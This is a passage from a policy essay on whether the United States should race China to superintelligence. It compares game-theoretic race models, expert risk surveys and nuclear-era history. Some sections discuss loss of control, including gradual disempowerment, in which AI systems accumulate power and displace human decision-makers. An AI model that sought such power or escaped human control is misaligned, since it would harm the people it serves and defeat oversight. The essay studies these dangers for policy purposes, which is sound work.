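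The example could easily give a different result. If Chinese dominance were half as bad as extinction, and China usually kept control of its AI, the two choices would be almost equally bad. And if American restraint led China to hold back too, so that the 20% fell below 10%, restraint would be the better choice even with the other assumptions unchanged.

Katzke and Futerman think that this last change is achievable. People often describe the race as a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by racing whatever the other does. They prefer to call it a trust dilemma, where each side wants to hold back as long as the other does. In their illustration, each country gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 point if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their printed table seems to have the last two numbers the wrong way round.)

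With those payoffs, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than an 11% chance that its rival will too. That is why Katzke and Futerman say that inspections could be far from perfect and still work. But the threshold depends on how good it is to win alone. If the lone racer got 9 points, a country would need to be more than 50% confident that its rival would hold back. If the lone racer got more than 10, the country should race even if it was sure that its rival wouldn't. A president who thinks the dangers of AI "won't happen" may well value winning alone at more than 10. So the argument that cooperation is rational persuades only governments that already believe in the danger.

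Dung (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argues instead that the winner might not gain a decisive advantage. The two arguments complement each other, because racing is very dangerous if superintelligence brings sudden dominance, and a country can survive coming second if it doesn't. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, likewise think that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. None of this rules out ordinary competition with China. Katzke and Futerman themselves say that America can pursue a general technological advantage without racing to superintelligence.

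### Using a lead to slow down

Aschenbrenner thought the danger of losing control was itself a reason to get ahead. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, he wrote that a country with "a healthy lead" could "cash in" part of it by doing extra alignment work during the most dangerous period. This is the best reply to the loss-of-control argument because it takes the risk seriously, but it holds only if the lead is long enough to complete that work.

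Amodei wants an extra year or two for safety work, which would fit within the lead that Anthropic hopes for by 2028 but not within the present one. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks even two years would be nowhere near enough. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), he argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. Both estimates are judgements, and the choice between them matters more than almost any fact about chips or Chinese policy.

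The argument against racing is weakest if alignment is very easy or impossible. If it's easy, developers don't need more time. If it's impossible, more time only postpones the disaster, unless people use it to agree never to build superintelligence. The argument is strongest in between, where a few more years of work would determine whether alignment succeeds. Amodei and Lifland both seem to think we are in this middle case, though they disagree about how many years are needed.

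The slowdowns offered so far are much shorter than a year. Amodei proposes that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors. Lifland's group estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. Anthropic has promised to try a 14-day wait, which would delay full automation by about two weeks if Anthropic kept it up throughout the period of rapid progress. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the industry to a driver doing 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, who needs to stop because slowing down a little won't be enough. But this comparison leaves out competition, and AI developers in a race also have to worry about what their rivals will do.

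It also matters how a country gets its lead. If America develops AI faster now to slow down later, it gives up time for safety work now to have more later. That could be worthwhile if researchers learn the most from the final models, but not if China speeds up in response. A country that gets its lead by denying its rival chips doesn't have to hurry its own developers. The argument that a lead gives researchers time for safety work therefore supports export controls much more strongly than it supports deregulating American companies.

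Someone would also have to decide to give up some of the lead for safety. The lead belongs to the country as a whole, and a company that slows down alone will fall behind other American companies before it falls behind China. Amodei wants companies in democracies to agree on limits together, but he says that some kinds of agreement are legally difficult without government help. Rendall and his co-authors object that Aschenbrenner assumed Washington would want to use its lead for safety, whereas the Trump administration has shown little concern about alignment. According to Amodei, a White House accord on superintelligence has since backed steps similar to his proposal for independent evaluators inside companies. Those steps are still far short of an agreement to give up months of an American lead.

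### If China kept going

Amodei's other reply is that a Chinese project would run the same risks. If American developers stopped for five years and Chinese developers didn't, people could still lose control of AI, and America would have much less influence over how it happened. Rendall and his co-authors accept that when many actors can each do something dangerous, the least cautious one decides whether it happens, a problem philosophers call the unilateralist's curse.

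This is a strong objection to stopping for longer than the lead lasts, but a much weaker one to slowing down while staying ahead, since American models would still be the most advanced and therefore the most likely to cause a disaster first. Slower American progress would probably slow Chinese companies a little too, because some of them rely on distillation from American models.

Beijing faces the same risks, so it also has a reason to be careful. The CCP doesn't want to lose control of AI any more than Washington does, and neither country gains if the other has a catastrophic accident. Rendall and his co-authors point out that during the Cold War, America shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, which make it harder to use a nuclear weapon without authorisation. They would like countries to share alignment methods in the same way. Sharing could help even without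 a treaty. But a method that makes AI obey its developers would make a Chinese system more useful to the CCP as well as safer for the world, so anyone who fears a Chinese superintelligence has a reason to hesitate.

Beijing first responded to Amodei's slowdown plan by dismissing it as a Cold War script (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). Because his essay had also asked Washington to stop selling powerful chips to China, this response is weak evidence of whether China would accept a slowdown without the chip ban.

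Lifland wants America to pause AI research as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate a slowdown with China. But if the talks failed and the CCP seemed determined to race regardless, Lifland would have America resume development as slowly as it could without losing. So even Lifland, who thinks Amodei's plan is far too weak, wouldn't let China win. Lifland and Amodei disagree about how much of its lead America should risk to find out whether China would slow down.

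### The futures in which people keep control

Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance of losing control of AI should still care who governs in the other 50% of futures. A commenter on *The Hopium Wars* put this as a formula in which the chance of permanent authoritarian rule equals the chance that people keep control of AI, multiplied by the chance of permanent authoritarian rule if they do.

The formula also shows why pessimists about alignment see less to gain from racing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an American victory would cut the chance of permanent authoritarian rule from 30% to 10% in futures where people keep control of AI. If people were certain to keep control, winning would reduce the overall chance of such rule by 20 percentage points. If they had only a 50% chance of keeping control, the reduction would be 10 points. That's still a lot, and it could justify a small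 added risk of losing control.

Tegmark replied in the comments that even someone who thought tyranny much more likely than extinction would be crazy to build AGI without a convincing plan for controlling it. He expected that America and China would both go on developing controllable AI, and that nuclear weapons would deter each from trying to conquer the other. That outcome would be better than tyranny or extinction, but it requires both countries to refrain from building AGI they can't control.

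### Losing control gradually

People could also lose control without any AI system seizing power. In what researchers call gradual disempowerment, people hand one decision after another to AI because those who do so outcompete those who don't, until humans have little say in what happens. A reader of Tegmark's essay found an early version of this idea in a 1959 novel by Stanisław Lem. One of its characters predicts that each superpower will build a computer to plan its strategy, and that each computer will first ask to be made bigger. If a parliament stops to debate its computer's request for money, the other side may get ahead, so parliaments lose their power.

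Rendall and colleagues touch on the same danger when they warn that AI systems built to accumulate power will displace those that aren't, and that this could end in catastrophe even if the systems are aligned. Better alignment would not be enough to prevent such a catastrophe, because every system could be doing what its owner asked. Racing contributes more directly to this danger than to a sudden takeover, because human approval takes time and a country in a close race has little to spare.

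A large lead could help, because a country that is well ahead can let people make decisions slowly without falling behind. But companies also compete with one another, as do armies in many countries other than China, so beating China would remove only part of the pressure to hand decisions to AI. If people lose control gradually, they have more time to notice and take decisions back. But whoever did so first would fall behind, so countries would need some of the same trust that they need to stop racing.

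## How models of a race weigh the two dangers

Researchers have been building mathematical models of the choice between racing and slowing down since at least 2013. They can't use the models to estimate how likely a rival's victory or a loss of control is, because they have to supply those probabilities themselves. But the models help them see which numbers matter.

### *Racing to the Precipice*

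*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the model that later researchers treat as the foundation. In the model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, a random number between zero and some maximum, and then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working as intended and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

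A team gets 1 point if it wins with an AI that works, 1 minus a number called enmity if another team does, and 0 if there is a disaster. At an enmity of 0 the teams don't care who wins, and at an enmity of 1 losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster.

The maximum capability matters because it determines how much a team can improve its chance of winning by dropping precautions. If capabilities run up to 10, dropping every precaution raises a team's score by at most 1, which will rarely change who wins. If they run only up to 0.5, even the weakest team can take first place this way.

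Armstrong and his co-authors then look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team could improve on by changing its own choice alone. Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1 and capabilities of up to 2, and neither knows its own capability or the other's. If one team lowers its safety level from 1 to 0.99, its chance of winning rises by half a percentage point. But if it wins, a disaster is now one percentage point more likely. Since the team already had a 50% chance of winning, this added risk cancels the gain, so both teams choose complete safety. If capabilities ran only up to 1, the same cut in safety would raise a team's chance of winning by twice as much. Both teams would then settle on a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster would be 50%.

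Disaster becomes more likely when the teams know their capabilities. If each of the two teams (again with capabilities of up to 2) knows its own capability but not its rival's, a weak team realises that it can win only by taking risks. Each team sets its safety level at half its capability, and the chance of disaster rises from zero to one in three. If both teams know both capabilities, it rises to 42%. The stronger team then takes as many precautions as it can without tempting the weaker team to undercut it. At an enmity of 1, its safety level equals its lead in capability, so a lead of 0.3 means a 70% chance of disaster and a lead of 1 means complete safety. If the teams know they are nearly level, the winner takes hardly any precautions.

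The formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster:

| Teams, enmity and maximum capability | Teams know nothing | Each team knows its own capability | Every team knows every capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 1, maximum 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5, maximum 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1, maximum 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5, maximum 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

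The race is always safest when the teams don't know anyone's capabilities, including their own. The last row shows that when enmity is low and cutting corners is effective, it can be safer for the teams to know each other's capabilities than for each to know only its own. If a weak team can see that its rival is just as weak, it doesn't have to cut corners for fear that the rival is stronger.

Both camps can find support in this model. A known lead makes the leader safer, as Aschenbrenner and Amodei hope. But reducing enmity also makes the leader safer, without anyone having to get further ahead. At an enmity of 0.5, a leader needs only half as large a lead to be completely safe. The result for leads also assumes that the leader fears a disaster at least as much as losing. A government that didn't believe in the danger would have no reason to use its lead to take precautions.

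### What happens to the country that is behind

In Armstrong's model each team chooses once, and only the winner's AI can do any harm. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) drops both assumptions. In its model, two states learn about a dangerous technology over time, and the one that is behind may catch up. In each period, each state can deploy the technology or wait to understand it better. A state that deploys a more powerful version is more likely to win, but also more likely to cause a disaster that hurts both states.

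In the model, a huge lead is fairly safe, but a moderate lead over a bitter enemy can be more dangerous than a tie. If the two states are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is so far behind that recklessness wouldn't help it, the laggard waits, and the danger rises if it catches up. If they are bitter enemies and the laggard is fairly close, it may gamble on a system it barely understands, because it expects to lose otherwise. In that case, catching up would make it more careful. The 12 to 24 month lead that Anthropic wants might be enough to make China give up, or it might leave China both desperate and close. The model can't show which, because none of its quantities can be converted into months.

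Stafford and his co-authors also found that safety research can backfire. In a hypothetical case, a government refuses to deploy a system with a 30% chance of causing a disaster but would accept a 15% chance. Halving the danger would then raise the risk from zero to 15%. This is a reason to be cautious about sharing partial safety methods with a rival, unless the rival is already deploying its most dangerous systems.

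There is a little experimental evidence about how laggards behave. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people playing a game chose unsafe over safe development more often when they were behind, and they also responded to their opponent's last move. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), which is about how language models play such a game, gives the rules. A safe choice moves a company forward by 1 and an unsafe choice by 1.5. The race lasts nine rounds on average, and the leader at the end wins a prize of 100. Unsafe choices raise the chance that a company loses everything it has earned. But a reckless company in this game ruins only itself, so the results are weak evidence about a danger that everyone shares. A player with a few points at stake is also a poor stand-in for a government.

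### Whether greater danger would stop a race

Modellers disagree about whether countries would hold back if they came to think AI was more dangerous. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats the race as a prisoner's dilemma, because it assumes that governments care more about being ahead of a rival than about being safe. Each side then cuts its alignment work to the minimum, whatever the other does.

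In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model two countries that each choose between a normal pace and a faster one that neglects risk. Whether they race depends on what their governments believe. If the advantage of being first is larger than the perceived risk, both are likely to speed up. If the perceived risk is larger, an agreement to hold back becomes stable, although both might still race because each expects the other to. In another RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) also finds that adding existential risks to the game could create conditions for cooperation.

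A 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, calculates how likely catastrophe must be before a country is better off not building superintelligence. It assumes that the country's rival has stopped, and that nothing happens if neither side builds it. Building it is then a gamble between winning and catastrophe. If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the gamble stops being worthwhile once the chance of catastrophe passes 10%. The threshold is 1% if catastrophe is 99 times as bad, and 50% if the two are equally large. How bad it would be to lose the race doesn't affect the threshold, because a country whose rival has stopped isn't going to lose. The post describes nine times as a conservative figure, but a commenter points out that a leader who expects superintelligence to cure ageing may see refusing to build it as a death sentence, and would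 accept much more risk.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches the opposite conclusion. Suppose a rival is about to deploy an AGI with a 20% chance of killing everyone, and yours would carry the same risk. That risk is the same whether you go first or wait, so you may as well try to win in the other 80% of cases. The same would be true if the risk were 60%, so a more likely or more terrible catastrophe doesn't make you more willing to wait. Countries just rush into worse bets, which is why Tan calls these cases a "suicide region".

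The arithmetic is right, but it assumes the rival will go ahead regardless. If the rival would also wait, or would take more care with more time, your decision changes the risk and the 20% no longer cancels out. Tan accepts that the RAND result can hold before a race begins and limits the claim to races already under way. So a lot depends on whether China is racing and would continue if America slowed down.

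Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model a race in which competitors can respond to each other as it unfolds. Two companies choose their speed at every moment while safety research advances steadily, and the chance of disaster rises as AI gets further ahead of safety. If the danger is low, both companies race. If it is moderate, they might both race or both hold back, depending on what each expects of the other. If it is high, holding back is an equilibrium and racing is not. The leading company then stops at a certain distance above the safe level and waits, even while the other keeps advancing to catch up. The model was built for companies, but Fudenberg and Koh think it might also apply to the United States and China.

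Fudenberg and Koh also find that companies are less likely to hold back if they can hide their best models for a while, because one that secretly pushes ahead can build a larger lead before the others respond. This seems to contradict Armstrong's result that knowledge is dangerous, but Armstrong's teams can't react to what they learn about each other's choices. American and Chinese developers can change course when the other side releases a new model, so Fudenberg and Koh's assumption that rivals can react fits this contest better. Their result is a good reason to want some transparency between the two countries.

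Roussel and colleagues model countries that choose between pausing, which carries no risk, and racing, which carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. Two countries that are nearly level tend to race. If one is well ahead, it may prefer to pause while the other keeps racing to try to overtake it. They find that a mutual pause is easier to sustain when winning brings a smaller advantage. Dung's doubts about whether winning would bring a decisive strategic advantage therefore affect how feasible a pause is, as well as how much winning is worth.

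None of the countries in these models contains several companies racing one another, as America does. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three laboratories going from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that beats human scientists in every field. When they compete, this takes 18 months. Under a common rule that sets one pace for all three, it takes 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to about 4%. One laboratory that slows down alone achieves much less. These figures are illustrative, and Gan took the 75% from a scenario by Lifland's group, which is more pessimistic than most. But the comparison shows how much danger could remain if China dropped out and American companies kept competing.

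### An example with invented numbers

The choice between racing and slowing down comes down to three quantities. Let *r* be the chance of losing control, an outcome worth 0. Let *w* be the chance that the United States leads if people keep control. An American-led future is worth 1, and a Chinese-led one is worth *c*, which is 1 minus the enmity in Armstrong's model. The expected value of a policy is then:

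(1 − *r*) × (*w* + (1 − *w*) × *c*)

Suppose that racing gives America a 90% chance of leading and carries a 20% chance of losing control, and that slowing down reduces these to 70% and 10%. These numbers are invented. They give:

- Racing: 0.80 × (0.9 + 0.1*c*) = 0.72 + 0.08*c*
- Slowing: 0.90 × (0.7 + 0.3*c*) = 0.63 + 0.27*c*

Racing and slowing down are equally good when 0.09 = 0.19*c*, or when *c* is about 0.47. Someone should therefore race if they think a Chinese-led future would be worth less than about half as much as an American-led one, and slow down if they think it would be worth more than that. If *c* is 0, racing is better even if slowing down would eliminate the risk of losing control, because racing gives 0.72 and slowing down would give 0.70.

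The answer changes if America can slow down without giving up its lead. Then *w* stays at 0.9 and slowing is worth 0.81 + 0.09*c*, which beats racing for any *c* of zero or more. China has the same chance of leading either way, so even people who dread a Chinese-led future should prefer the policy that makes losing control less likely. This is the reasoning behind Amodei's rule that democracies should slow down only as much as their lead allows.

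Other changes to the assumptions move the break-even point a long way:

| Change to the example | Racing is better if *c* is below |
|---|---|
| No change | 0.47 |
| Slowing reduces *r* only to 0.18 | 0.88 |
| Racing adds a 10% chance of a war worth 0 | 0.09 |
| Slowing adds a 10% chance of a war worth 0 | 0.94 |

If slowing down barely helps, it isn't worth risking the lead, unless a Chinese-led future would be nearly as good as an American-led one. So it matters a great deal whether Lifland is right that even two extra years would be far from enough.

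The risk of war can strengthen or weaken the case for racing. Katzke and Futerman think a race makes war between great powers more likely. If racing carried a 10% chance of a war as bad as losing control, the case for it would nearly disappear. If the war destroyed half the value of the future, the same chance would lower the break-even point only to about 0.28. But someone who thinks weakness invites attack would count the risk of war against not racing, and if both policies carried the same risk, the break-even point wouldn't change.

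The value of *c* can also be below zero, which means that a Chinese-led future would be worse than losing control. At a *c* of −1, racing is worth 0.64 and slowing is worth 0.36, and racing would remain the better choice until its risk of losing control passed 55%. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang worry about people who apply "Better dead than Red" to AI, but those people are reasoning correctly if they really believe a Chinese-led future would be that bad. Armstrong's model and *Safety Not Guaranteed* both exclude this case by assuming that nobody prefers a disaster to losing. Even at a *c* of −1, though, slowing down within the lead is better than racing, by 0.72 to 0.64.

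### Whether slowing within a lead would work

The example assumes that slowing down halves the risk and that America can do it without losing its lead. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) tries to work out both from a model of two countries. The leader is six months ahead, but if it stops completely, the follower needs 12 months to catch up. At first, the follower gets about four-fifths of its progress from copying the leader, but it runs out of things to copy as it gets closer.

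In this model, the chance of a catastrophe is 80% if both countries race. It falls to 29% if the leader stops improving its AI for 12 months while continuing safety research, and to 27% if both countries stop for 12 months. The follower's cooperation in a 12-month pause therefore lowers the risk by only two percentage points. Cooperation matters for longer pauses, because a leader that stops alone for more than 12 months gets overtaken. If both stop for 24 months, the risk is 7%.

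These results depend heavily on an assumption about how the danger ends. Gan assumes that once one country has built AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, the other country's AI stops being dangerous too, perhaps because the first country intervenes. If the other country's AI remains dangerous until that country has also reached this level, the risk after a 24-month pause by both countries is 79% instead of 7%, which makes the pause look nearly useless. Nobody knows which assumption is closer to the truth.

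Some ways of slowing down also make things worse. Capping the risk the leader may run each month reduces the risk from the leader's own AI from 75% to 65%, but raises the world's risk from 80% to 97%. The cap slows the leader most near the end, when AI is most dangerous, which gives the less careful follower time to catch up. The 69-month pace that suits three competing laboratories would let a foreign rival overtake after about 14 months. These exact figures deserve little trust because they come from the same pessimistic scenario and assume that the follower learns about safety half as fast as the leader. But the general point is sound. A country that wants to slow down without losing its lead should stop or slow early and be ready to speed up again if its rival gets close.

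### What experts think the risk is

In 2023, Grace and colleagues ran the best-known survey on the risk, with 2,778 AI researchers. They asked 1,321 of them how likely future progress in AI was to wipe out humanity or leave it disempowered in a "similarly permanent and severe" way. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is higher because a minority gave very large numbers.

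More recent figures don't improve on it much:

- The authors of *Views on AI Existential Risk* put a slightly altered version of the question to the audience of a public event at Harvard. Before the event, the median answer was between 40% and 60%. But people who attend an event about AI risk are more worried than most.
- Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, gave the original question to 241 language models from 33 developers. Almost all of them named loss of control as the most likely cause. Language models learn from what people write about AI, so this is closer to a summary of human opinion than to new evidence.
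- Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave a mean estimate of 5% for human extinction or near-extinction by 2100, about three points of it from AI. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), in an updated version, reports this figure as of March 2026. It leaves out futures in which people survive but lose control.

Well-known individuals disagree even more. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates of 10 to 20% from Geoffrey Hinton, 10 to 25% from Amodei and 99.9% from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. It warns that many experts give no time frame and that they mean different things by "doom". Another caveat is that Amodei's company sells AI. Yann LeCun, another prominent AI researcher, thinks the risk is effectively zero, according to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025). Field surveyed AI experts and found that many, though highly skilled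 in machine learning, knew little about the main ideas in AI safety. That is a reason to give their low estimates less weight, but the people who know those ideas best often studied them because they were already worried.

The answer in the worked example depends on which of these risk estimates is used. Suppose that slowing down halves the risk, and that America's chance of leading is still 90% if it races and 70% if it slows. If the risk from racing is 5%, the median answer, racing is better unless *c* is above 0.87. If it is 16.2%, the mean answer from the same people, racing is better only if *c* is below 0.58. If it is 50%, as in the Harvard audience, slowing is better even if a Chinese-led future is worth nothing.

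The survey results are also less useful to a government than an estimate of how much the risk would fall if America slowed down by a year, and none of these researchers or forecasters made one. Two people who both put the risk at 10% could disagree completely about how much a year of alignment work would help.

There is even less evidence on *c*. None of these surveys asked how much worse a Chinese-led future would be than an American-led one. Gan needed a value for being the country in control and simply chose one, explaining that no evidence guides the choice. People's estimates of *c* depend on what they expect each government to do with the power and how long they expect that power to last.

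## What past arms races and war games show

The best evidence of how often governments misjudge a rival, and of what they do with a lead, comes from the arms races of the 20th century, especially the nuclear ones. We can't learn either from a formal model. There were only a few of these races, and people tend to cite whichever suits their side, so they aren't a sound basis for calculating odds. But they include real examples of most of the mistakes that each camp accuses the other of making.

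### The race against a German bomb

Many of the physicists who urged America and Britain to build an atomic bomb were afraid that Hitler would get one first. In June 1942 Arthur Compton, who directed atomic research in Chicago, warned that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they "should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943". Wellerstein (2015) points out in *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?* that Compton had no intelligence about German work. Compton's fear seems to have been genuine, but it also helped his case for speeding up his own project. Sam Altman's talk of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" similarly helped OpenAI's request for public money 75 years later.

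That same month, Germany decided against a crash programme. Its physicists and its armaments chief, Albert Speer, thought a bomb would take three or four years, too long to affect the war (Haydn Belfield and Christian Ruhl, *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'*, Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022).

By the end of 1943, British intelligence had concluded that Germany's atomic bomb project was making no real progress. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, replied in January 1944 that he couldn't accept this as final while there were definite possibilities that it was wrong. In November 1944 Samuel Goudsmit, leading a scientific mission through newly captured territory, also concluded that Germany had no bomb and wasn't about to get one. Joseph Rotblat then left Los Alamos because the reason for being there had gone. According to Wellerstein, he was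 the only scientist to leave for that reason. In August 1945 the United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan. OSTI's *Atomic Rivals and the ALSOS Mission* notes that Japan's own atomic research had not got very far.

This history shows how hard it is to stop a bomb project, but not that it was a mistake to start one. Belfield and Ruhl think the scientists were "surely right" to push for a bomb in 1942, given how little they knew about Germany. But Wellerstein argues that a German bomb was so unacceptable to Groves that even a remote possibility of one could justify nearly anything. Someone who feels the same way about a Chinese superintelligence will find it just as hard to say what evidence would persuade them to slow down.

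Some of the physicists developing the atomic bomb worried that an explosion might ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone, but they calculated from known physics that it almost certainly wouldn't. AI developers have no comparable calculation for the risk of losing control of AI.

### Four years of monopoly

From July 1945 until the first Soviet test in August 1949, the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, but it came nowhere near dominating the world. Communist parties backed by Moscow took over Eastern Europe, and when the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin in 1948, the Americans and British flew in food and coal instead of fighting their way through.

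This restraint is a reason to trust America with a large lead in AI, but it is hard to tell how much of it was due to weakness. America had about nine bombs in 1946 and about 50 in 1948, with few aircraft able to carry them, and the Soviet army could have responded to an attack by overrunning much of Western Europe. Some people wanted to use the monopoly more aggressively. Bertrand Russell, who later campaigned for nuclear disarmament, argued that the West should threaten the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic energy. A government with superintelligence might also be tempted to use its advantage aggressively, and have much less reason to fear retaliation.

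The atomic monopoly also gives some support to doubts that a lead in AI would bring a decisive strategic advantage. That support is limited because a lead in AI could widen through recursive self-improvement, which atomic bombs aren't capable of. And coming first did matter at least once. In the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, Sam Roggeveen argues that the Second World War would surely have turned out differently if Germany, Japan or the Soviet Union had built the bomb before America, but finds it less clear that coming second, third or fourth made much difference in the Cold War. On this view, the value of an AI lead depends partly on whether the United States and China are in a fight for survival or a long contest for advantage.

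The American nuclear monopoly ended almost four years before the earliest date Washington had thought probable, partly because Soviet spies had copied American designs. The historian Vince Houghton writes that American scientists, soldiers, spies and politicians had agreed that a Soviet bomb was unlikely before 1953. This is a warning for anyone who, like Amodei, wants democracies to slow down only as much as their lead allows. A government that believed in 1945 that it had an eight-year lead, and planned to slow down for six of those years, would have lost its lead after four.

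### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 America offered to give up the bomb on its own terms. Its envoy, Bernard Baruch, proposed to the United Nations that an international authority should own or manage every dangerous atomic activity, starting with uranium mines. The authority would inspect every country, and no government could veto the punishment of a violator. America would dispose of its bombs once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted a ban on all atomic weapons first and arrangements for inspection later. That December, ten of the twelve members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for the American plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan went no further.

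Stalin had ordered a crash programme in August 1945, and probably would have rejected any plan that let foreign inspectors into the country. But this plan gave the Soviets an extra reason to refuse, because if both countries had stopped work in 1946, only the Americans would have known how to build a bomb. A country that is ahead in AI would have the same problem if it proposed a freeze, since the follower would have to accept second place and trust the leader not to start again.

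One failed negotiation with Stalin doesn't prove that the leading country can never get a deal. Washington and Moscow agreed in 1963 to stop testing nuclear weapons anywhere except underground, and in 1972 to limit long-range missiles. By then the Soviet Union had a large arsenal of its own, and each side could detect explosions and count missile silos from a distance. An AI agreement would probably be harder to check.

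### The missile gap

In the late 1950s many American experts wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was well ahead in intercontinental missiles and might use them for blackmail or a surprise attack. John F. Kennedy campaigned on this "missile gap" in 1960. Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on nuclear strategy at RAND, later revealed that a 1961 intelligence estimate had put the number of Soviet intercontinental missiles at four, when America had about 40.

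Belfield and Ruhl blame the mistake partly on how the government handled disagreement. The US Army and Navy had doubted the gap, but officials sidelined their views, and the true figures stayed secret for years. Meanwhile, America rushed to build missiles it didn't need for deterrence. Belfield and Ruhl argue that this sprint hastened today's danger, in which a president who is told that missiles are coming has only minutes to choose a response. *Racing Towards Risk* (2025), a report by the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, still lists inadvertent use among the dangers of a nuclear build-up.

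It's less clear that American restraint would have prevented this. The Soviet Union flew the first intercontinental missile in 1957, and by the mid-1970s it had more of them than America did. Critics of arms control have long disputed the "action-reaction" model, in which each side builds because the other does. *Is There A (New) Strategic Arms Race?* (Trachtenberg, 2020) draws on the strategist Albert Wohlstetter's 1970s argument that the United States had not instigated the arms race. An article in the national security magazine War on the Rocks describes three Cold War studies prompted by concern that the same model had led to deeply flawed American policy.

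Whether American restraint on AI would also slow China depends on how well this model fits Beijing. The missile gap can't settle that question. It shows only that Americans overestimated how many missiles the Soviets had, and a country that is behind can still be racing.

### A treaty that one side broke

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, promising not to develop, produce or stockpile germ weapons. It then built the largest biological weapons programme in history, with tens of thousands of staff working on diseases such as anthrax, plague and smallpox. The convention did not provide for inspectors. A country that suspected cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

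In 1979 anthrax leaked from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Moscow blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the truth but couldn't prove it, and the West learned how big the Soviet biological weapons programme was only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had violated the Biological Weapons Convention.

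Soviet cheating on the biological weapons treaty is the best historical reason to refuse an AI agreement that relies on promises. But the United States had abandoned its biological weapons in 1969, before there was a treaty, and suffered no military harm as a result, because its nuclear weapons still deterred an attack. It might not be as safe from cheating on an AI pause, if secretly breaking the pause could give a rival a decisive strategic advantage.

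Some of those who cheated also thought they were in a race. Ken Alibek, a leading scientist in the Soviet programme, later wrote that he had believed the Americans were secretly making germ weapons too, until he visited former American sites in 1991. Inspections might have reassured the Soviets about the Americans as well as exposing the Soviet programme.

### Knowing when a race is real

Belfield and Ruhl conclude that policymakers should treat claims of new arms races with suspicion and work harder to find out what rivals are really doing. They expect AI to be especially prone to false alarms, because software is harder to verify than missiles. They cite the engineer Missy Cummings, who argues that a country can easily fake progress in AI, and its rivals may then spend heavily trying to achieve something that can't be done.

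Their warning about how people come to believe in races holds up better than their evidence against an "AI gap" with China. They wrote in 2022, before ChatGPT, and based their case on American and allied strength in chips, research and talent. A government deciding what to do now needs current measurements. Some of these are easier to get than counts of Soviet missiles were, since anyone can test a Chinese model that is open-weight (one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter). Models that a developer keeps to itself are harder to assess.

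Americans have underestimated their rivals as well as overestimated them. They believed in a German bomb project and a Soviet missile lead that didn't exist, but they also expected the Soviet bomb years too late and badly underestimated the Soviet biological weapons programme. People on each side of the debate about racing remember the mistakes that support their view. The German case suggests that better intelligence may not be enough to slow a race, since Groves had good intelligence by early 1944 and kept going. It might help for a government to decide in advance what evidence about China would lead it to slow down, because by the time that evidence arrives, too many people may have a stake in explaining it away.

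### Intelligence Rising

No past arms race involved a technology that might plan and act against its own makers, so researchers have also acted out a race to build one. The best-documented game is Intelligence Rising, which grew out of role-playing exercises at Oxford and Cambridge. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024.

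Usually two teams play governments, such as the United States and China, and two play technology companies. Each turn, every team secretly chooses up to two policy actions, which can be almost anything, and divides its research effort among the branches of a "technology tree" that sets out which advances depend on which. The facilitator then reveals and resolves all the moves at once. Teams also have a budget and scores for soft, hard and cyber power. A full game takes four or five hours, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025), and the designers have tried to shorten it without success.

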